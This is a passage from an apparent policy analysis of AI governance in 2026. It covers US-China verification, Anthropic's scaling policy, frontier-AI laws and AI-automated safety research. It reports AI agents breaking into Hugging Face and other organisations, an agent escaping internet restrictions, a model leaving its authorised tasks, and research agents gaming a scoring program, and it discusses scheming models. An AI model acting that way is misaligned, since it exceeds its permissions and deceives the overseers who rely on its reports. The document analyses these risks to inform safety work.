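Governments have moved only a little way in this direction. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in an interview for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council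 official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

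None of these announcements limits training or provides for chip inspections. The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check through chips, because a data centre looks much the same whether or not an officer reviews the AI's recommendation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

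The US Congress may produce a useful tool for checking an agreement sooner than diplomats do. The pending defence bill includes a requirement to track exported chips. The requirement is meant to catch smugglers and would give China no information about chips inside the United States. But manufacturers would have a reason to develop secure location checks, which a treaty could later extend to both countries.

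### Hidden clusters, better algorithms and mistrust

A country might secretly train a model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, linked into one cluster of 100,000. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so satellite images would probably not reveal which sites were involved. Even if splitting the work raised its cost by 30%, a government could afford it.

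For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so a country would have trouble getting 100,000 of them without inspectors having recorded any. This works less well if advanced AI arrives late, because China may by then have many more factories that make advanced chips, and it would have to let inspectors into them.

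A secret project also needs everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 95%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to 26%. A government that chooses loyal staff and punishes informers could reduce the chance further, and Baker and colleagues accept that nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work under such conditions.

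Better algorithms will weaken these checks just as they weaken export controls, because a dangerous model will need fewer chips. But developers with the most chips can use the better algorithms too, so they will usually reach each new level of ability first. Inspectors who watch only the largest clusters could still slow the most advanced work and give everyone else time to prepare before smaller clusters can produce the same abilities.

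Each country would also suspect that the other had hidden a weakness in the verification hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat trust between countries as a requirement that engineering alone can't meet. The companion processor can be much slower and simpler than an AI chip, so experts from both countries could examine its whole design. With several independent layers, one hidden weakness wouldn't defeat the system. But a device that can switch off a rival's chips could also be used as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

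Scher and Thiergart do not solve the problem of attacks by very capable AI. Security experts define the most serious attack by a government as roughly the work of 1,000 people over several years. With human-level AI, the same government might assign 100,000 expert AI systems to an attack. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design tools today that could withstand superintelligent attackers. If they are right, an agreement has to slow AI development before AI becomes superintelligent.

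### Whether readiness would slow takeoff

If AI arrives early and takeoff is fast, secure chips will come too late to help. A register might let two frightened governments agree on an emergency halt, but they would have only weeks to negotiate it and send inspectors. If AI arrives early but takeoff is slow, the register and inspections could support a first agreement, and secure chips could reach data centres while AI was still improving. Governments would probably have seen alarming incidents by then, and so would have a reason to accept intrusive checks.

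Verification tools could be most valuable if AI arrives late and would otherwise take off quickly, because an agreement already in force could slow the takeoff, while training more researchers or improving interpretability prepares people for a fast one. If AI arrives late and gradually, governments have the most time to build the tools, but they could also start later, so work in 2027 makes less difference.

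Having the tools ready would make a slow takeoff somewhat more likely, because two governments that wanted to slow down could each check that the other was doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a fast takeoff is 50%. If governments would use a ready system in one in five of those cases, and it would work half the time, the chance falls to 45%. It doesn't fall if governments never want an agreement, and nothing they agreed in 2026 commits them to one.

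The rule would also have to cover running models, not just training them. Takeoff could come from millions of copies of an existing model doing AI research, without a training run above the limit. Restricting chips to groups of 128 with slow outside connections would stop large training runs, but each group could still run models that do AI research. To slow that kind of takeoff, inspectors would have to know what work the chips were doing, which requires either secure hardware that doesn't exist yet or access to code that governments will be very reluctant to give.

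## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the laws on frontier developers

A company that decides to limit its own AI can stop a training run the same day, while two governments may need years to agree on limits and build ways to check them. Company policy therefore seems to be the safety effort that takes effect soonest. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, before any rival had such a policy. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

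### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

Under the original policy, Anthropic tests new models for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. If a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place.

One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate AI models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It also limits who can get an exemption, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protects the model's weights against theft. Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and first activated them in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.

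The threshold that matters most for takeoff speed concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring $9^2 = 81$-fold growth. The second way also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, rather than more staff or chips, and that the trend would likely lead to even faster progress.

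### From a pledge to pause to version 3.0

Until February 2026, the policy was based on a pledge not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with this pledge.

Anthropic had already loosened some of the surrounding rules. Its explanations were sensible, but the changes made the policy easier to satisfy. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users, not from the few employees who might be capable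 of theft.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. It admitted, however, that such judgements were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. For automated AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading governments could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

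Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases, but it doesn't have to.

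The new version added a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but they put some pressure on the company. In February Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on 6 October, though it judged the result itself.

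### The argument over dropping the pledge

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked over more than two years and fixing what had not.

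This reasoning partly conflicts with another part of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers reward companies that adopt them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If safety practices spread this way, rivals might also copy a credible promise to pause. But Amodei says the effect is strongest for the leading company, and Anthropic could lose that position if it paused for long.

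Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that many people relied on those promises when making important decisions. Both are right, but the pledge was limited. A promise that a company may withdraw when rivals won't match it is weakest in a close race, when the company is under the most pressure to move before its safeguards are ready.

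GovAI concludes that it's better for Anthropic to be honest about these limits than to keep commitments it won't follow. It thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new version and how other companies react.

Critics also judge the change alongside Anthropic's other behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed the dropped pledge together with Anthropic's huge spending on compute and on speeding up its own research. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

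### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold so that it would not count as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define.

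Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed on 14 August and put the acceleration below the threshold of 2. METR saw the private version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated from its figures that the true factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

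METR later estimated, using data up to October, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold lies well inside that interval, so measurement alone couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought it already had.

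Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

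On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The statement appeared in a document for investors, whom a company can't legally mislead, rather than in one of the reports created under Anthropic's safety policy.

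Using a forecast was sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But it makes the consequences less clear, because the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's filing didn't name a model, and the company had said the day before that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't cross the threshold. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold doesn't require the company to slow down.

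### What made companies stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence about what makes a company do so. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters covered OpenAI's cancelled release of a new model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Several of these pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error.

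| What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same break-in, and concern about the hacking ability of its GPT-6 Astra model | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
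| All other training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | No new date announced with the decision |
| Training of Anthropic's next frontier model | Anthropic raised its own safety standards | At least six weeks, from November to January |

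Incidents explain most of these decisions better than written policy does. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests the existing rules had not dealt adequately with what happened at Hugging Face. Anthropic's halts also match neither of the situations in which its policy requires a delay.

Written policy probably had its greatest effect on OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. But the break-in had happened less than a month earlier, which gave OpenAI another reason to be careful.

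The decision on GPT-6.1 comes closest to how safety policies are supposed to work, since OpenAI tested the model, disliked the result and didn't release it. Outside pressure may have helped. By then a US senator had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining several AI companies, according to Axios.

Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that didn't follow an incident or a worrying test. Amodei said no breach, or credible concern about one, had prompted it, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and said it had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But METR's findings, the planned share sale and Amodei's public call for a slowdown each gave the company a reason to be seen acting carefully,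 and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

The earlier pauses were narrow. Anthropic finished training two unreleased models around the time it had stopped its riskier training environments, one in August or September and the other in September or October. The November delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. At the doubled pace METR found, Anthropic gains an extra year of ordinary progress every year. Even stopping all its research for six weeks would have reduced that gain by only about 12 weeks. Pauses this short also let very little unused hardware accumulate.

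The record supports part of the claim that company policy helps soonest. Companies stopped work within days or weeks of deciding to, and some safeguards helped immediately. But Anthropic took 20 months after first publishing its policy to activate ASL-3, because it had to develop the protections first. A company can make a rule quickly, but following it may require equipment and methods that take years to build. If companies mostly stop work after incidents, their policies protect people only when a warning incident comes before the disaster.

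### How far capability can move between checks

If capability doubles every $d$ months and a company checks it every $t$ months, it grows between checks by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

Anthropic estimated in June that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.8-fold ($2^{6/4}$) between checks six months apart, so a model that could do a day's work at one check could do almost three days' work at the next. If progress became three times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 40 days and the growth between checks would be about 23-fold ($2^{4.5}$), enough to go from a day's work to more than a month's.

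Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. A Risk Report can describe models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so public information can be about seven months old by the time the next report appears. For example, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report covered models up to 15 July. The next could come as late as mid-February 2027.

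| Time between checks | Growth at today's pace | Growth at three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4-fold | 38-fold |

These numbers measure task length, which isn't a direct measure of danger. A model could do tasks 23 times as long without being any better at deceiving people, or it could gain a dangerous skill during a single doubling of task length.

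The 30-day rule holds up much better than the six-monthly report, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier, and it might not notice in time. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Anthropic also took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If capability doubled every four months, it would grow almost 7-fold in eleven months.

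Outside review takes time too. METR published its assessment on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date the August report covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models. Over that period, capability would grow about 1.9-fold at today's pace and 6.9-fold at three times the pace.

One solution is to schedule checks by growth instead of by date. Version 2.0 required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. With the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows fourfold in about 7.6 months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold yearly growth, it takes 3.8 months, and at three times the pace it takes 2.5 months. The checks become more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone rewriting the rule. However, Anthropic's models could become more capable through changes that effective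 compute doesn't capture.

Anthropic is also trying *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with almost the same access as employees. Amodei reports that they have started work. Someone there every day could warn of a problem long before the next report, so this is the most promising part of Anthropic's approach if takeoff is fast. The evaluators would still need the company to listen, because under Anthropic's policy its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a model.

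### Promises made by companies that may not last

If advanced AI arrives in 2040, speed will matter less than whether the rules have survived. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, about one every four months. At that rate it would revise the policy roughly 40 more times before 2040.

Frequent revision can be useful. A policy written for the models of 2023 would be a poor guide to those of 2040, and some changes have strengthened oversight of Anthropic. In April, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold it to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But a future chief executive and board could also weaken the rules. They would have to consult the trust about changes and publish the result, but they wouldn't need its consent. Investors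 may also have much more influence if Anthropic becomes a publicly traded company.

A larger problem is that Anthropic may not be a leading developer by 2040. Its policy won't bind the companies that replace it, and a newcomer might have made no safety promises of its own. The policy's lasting value comes mostly from what others copy from it. GovAI notes that company frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

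### Laws and their start dates

A law can cover companies that don't exist yet, and a company can't repeal it. But passing a law and bringing it into force usually takes much longer than adopting a company policy. The main laws on frontier developers take effect on very different dates.

| Law | Start date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents |
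| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | For the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois | 2028 | Audits |

Ord's forecast implies about a 7% chance that transformative AI arrives before the audits in Illinois begin, if the probability rises evenly over the first three years. Lifland and colleagues' forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts will exist by then.

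The deadlines in these laws can also be too slow if AI progress speeds up. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. At three times today's pace, capability would grow by about 30% in 15 days, so the report would still be useful. But capability would grow 512-fold in a year, so an annual audit would describe models the company had long since replaced.

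SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million. But California enforces only the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, and Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, much as it could change a voluntary promise, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

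Amodei now wants stronger federal legislation. Under his proposal, companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as commercial release. It would also require embedded evaluators, limit self-improvement by AI, and control the pace of development. Those powers would be much more useful in a fast takeoff than a law that applies only when a product is released to customers.

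However, a federal law could weaken existing protection. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz thought it wasn't clearly better than passing no bill. Political support for strict limits is also uncertain, since President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. In September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

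Even a law that has passed may take effect late. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date. If advanced AI arrives late, legislators will have many more chances to delay, weaken or repeal today's laws. But they have to do so in public and over the objections of anyone the law protects, while a company's leadership can change a voluntary policy much more easily.

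### Company policy and law in the four combinations

If AI arrives early and takeoff is fast, the most useful company measures are those already running, such as secure computers, logs of what AI systems are doing, and evaluators with enough access to notice trouble. A company with these in place could stop within hours. A report every six months would be almost useless during a takeoff lasting weeks. Existing laws would help people report incidents, and the EU could order a company to withdraw a model from its market, but the company could still use the model for its own research in the United States.

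Company policy does the most good if advanced AI arrives early but improves gradually. Developers can then correct their safeguards after each incident, and today's leading companies are likely to stay important for much of the takeoff. The laws in New York and Illinois would take effect during that period, and legislators could give regulators more power based on evidence from the first accidents.

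If advanced AI arrives late and takeoff is fast, today's company promises will be worth little unless some of them have become law. Laws already in place could be very valuable, because nobody will have time to pass new ones once takeoff begins. Their value depends on a regulator with the legal power to halt work inside a company and enough expert staff to know when to use that power. None of the four laws in the table creates a regulator that can stop a company from training a model for its own use.

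If advanced AI comes late and gradually, governments will have time to write laws in response to what happens, so passing one now matters less. Early laws would mainly help by training officials and collecting years of incident reports. They could also do some harm if they focused attention on the wrong things, such as the amount of compute used in training after developers had shifted most of their compute to other uses.

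## Handing safety research to AI systems

Training researchers, explaining how models work and passing laws all take years, largely because people do the work. AI systems may soon do some of it much faster. The plan is to use AI that is about as good at research as human experts to work out how to make far stronger systems safe, before anyone builds them. For example, OpenAI's former superalignment team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

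In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to make this work. He describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI helps to build more capable AI, which could drive a fast takeoff. In the second, AI labour makes AI safer, which lets people safely use more capable systems for further safety work. If only the first loop speeds up, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep pace. AI could also help to restrain the first loop, for example by forecasting risks or designing better ways to verify a treaty.

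Carlsmith thinks the best time to hand safety research to AI systems is a "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve safety but can't take over, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure there will be one. AI may learn to do capability research long before it can do safety research, or it may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to use it.

### How much work fits into the period

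A simple formula gives the amount of AI labour available for safety:

$$\text{safety labour}=N\times s\times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI researchers, counted by how many human experts they could replace, $s$ is the share working on safety, and $T$ is the length of the period in years. The table gives the amount of safety work, in researcher-years, if a developer can run the equivalent of 100,000 researchers throughout the period.

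| Share given to safety | Period of two months | Period of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 167 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 833 | 15,000 |
| 30% | 5,000 | 90,000 |

If a developer gave 5% of its AI labour to safety, two months of that labour would equal about 1.4 years of work by the 600 or so people in technical AI safety in 2025, and three years would equal 25 years of their work. To do 25 years' worth in two months, the developer would have to give safety 90% of its AI labour, which is hard to imagine in a close race.

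The formula overstates what large numbers can achieve, because some steps have to follow one another. Suppose a research programme needs $k$ rounds of experiments, and researchers design each round using the results of the last. If each experiment runs for a time $d$, and each round also needs $w$ researcher-years of preparation and analysis that AI systems can divide among themselves, the programme takes

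$$k\left(d+\frac{w}{Ns}\right)$$

A programme of 20 rounds, each with two weeks of experiments and 40 researcher-years of other work, would take 5,000 AI researchers about 48 weeks. Doubling the number of researchers would save only four weeks. In two months, 5,000 researchers would finish three rounds, and an unlimited number would finish four. In three years, 5,000 would finish the programme with about two years to spare.

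### Ten faults that researchers can measure

The best evidence that AI can already do some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), by a group based mainly at Anthropic. The group asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests that contain a jailbreak. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and shared the result with the other agents.

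The score combined results from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each fault. If the original model scored $b$ on a benchmark and the retrained one scored $x$, the method had closed a fraction $(x-b)/(1-b)$ of the gap to a perfect score. The program took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

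For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault and saw the scores as they went, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after a test. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. The results do show that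 agents are a cheap way to search for a fix once people have defined success. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150.

Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these cases became a reported result. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

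Another of the group's experiments comes closer to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that particular score, and the two models were almost equally capable. In a fast takeoff, the capability gap between the AI doing the safety work and the AI it works on could be much larger.

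The steps in these experiments were also very short, with each of the five agents trying about 30 methods in two days. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each test took two days, 30 tests in a row would take two months, the whole of the shorter period in the table. Chen and colleagues worry that such slow tests will make safety research progress more slowly than capability research.

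### Two questions without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

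The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments, though people had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, and when those failed, it argued that no such method could work.

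More feedback didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer assessed one paper through 15 rounds of revision and never recommended accepting it, but the agent added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

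The authors may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's designers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But some of the faults, such as going over the page limit, were obvious. Kirgis and colleagues have also published the reviews and much of the agents' work so others can check their conclusions.

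Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't explain why one went well and the other badly. The agents competed with one day of human work in the first study and with months of it in the second. The more important difference is that the agents in the first study always knew whether a change had helped, while those in the second had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach.

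Success on measurable tasks therefore carries over to the parts of open-ended research that have a clear test, such as writing code, running experiments and repeating a result on another model. It is weak evidence that a system can choose a good question or recognise a dead end. More labour wouldn't supply that judgment. Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. But two papers are a very small sample, and the group plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

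### Work that people can't check

The main objection to the plan is that people would have to rely on safety research they can't properly judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could be catastrophic even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see what it does, so they have to run indirect tests, decide what each test shows about real behaviour, and combine the results.

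Combining the results of AI-written safety papers is hard because the papers may share assumptions. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, then read ten AI-written papers, each of which favours safety by two to one. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, they may provide only as much evidence as one paper, which would leave the risk at 33%. People who wrongly treat the papers as independent could therefore release a dangerous model even if each paper assessed its own evidence correctly.

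Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find than those in human research. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors they notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery relied on the same basic technique. Five thousand copies of one AI may therefore be much less useful than 5,000 independent researchers.

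In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats checking AI's safety research as a serious problem, but one that people can approach in stages. Some safety research aims to improve a measurable score. A larger part resembles ordinary science, in which people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new ones, and he thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety plan has overlooked a threat, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop and test better ways of checking the conceptual work. Companies will also need to check AI's work in other sciences before they can sell it, so they have a commercial reason to help develop checking methods.

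Both sides agree that conceptual judgement is the hard part, but they disagree about whether a checking method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. Kirgis and colleagues' study slightly supports Carlsmith's view, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts did. However, both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

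If an AI might be scheming, Carlsmith would still consider using it for research that people can check thoroughly, with strict limits on what else it can do. He calls this very dangerous and wants it to be temporary. He quotes other critics, Leahy and colleagues, who argue that people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to help with it. He also describes the view, held by leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2024, that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. Either approach would probably need a very long pause in AI development, which Carlsmith doubts people can achieve. The critics have a good argument against trusting AI with the final judgement about safety, but a weaker one against using it to search for fixes that people can test.

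### What to leave for later, and what to do first

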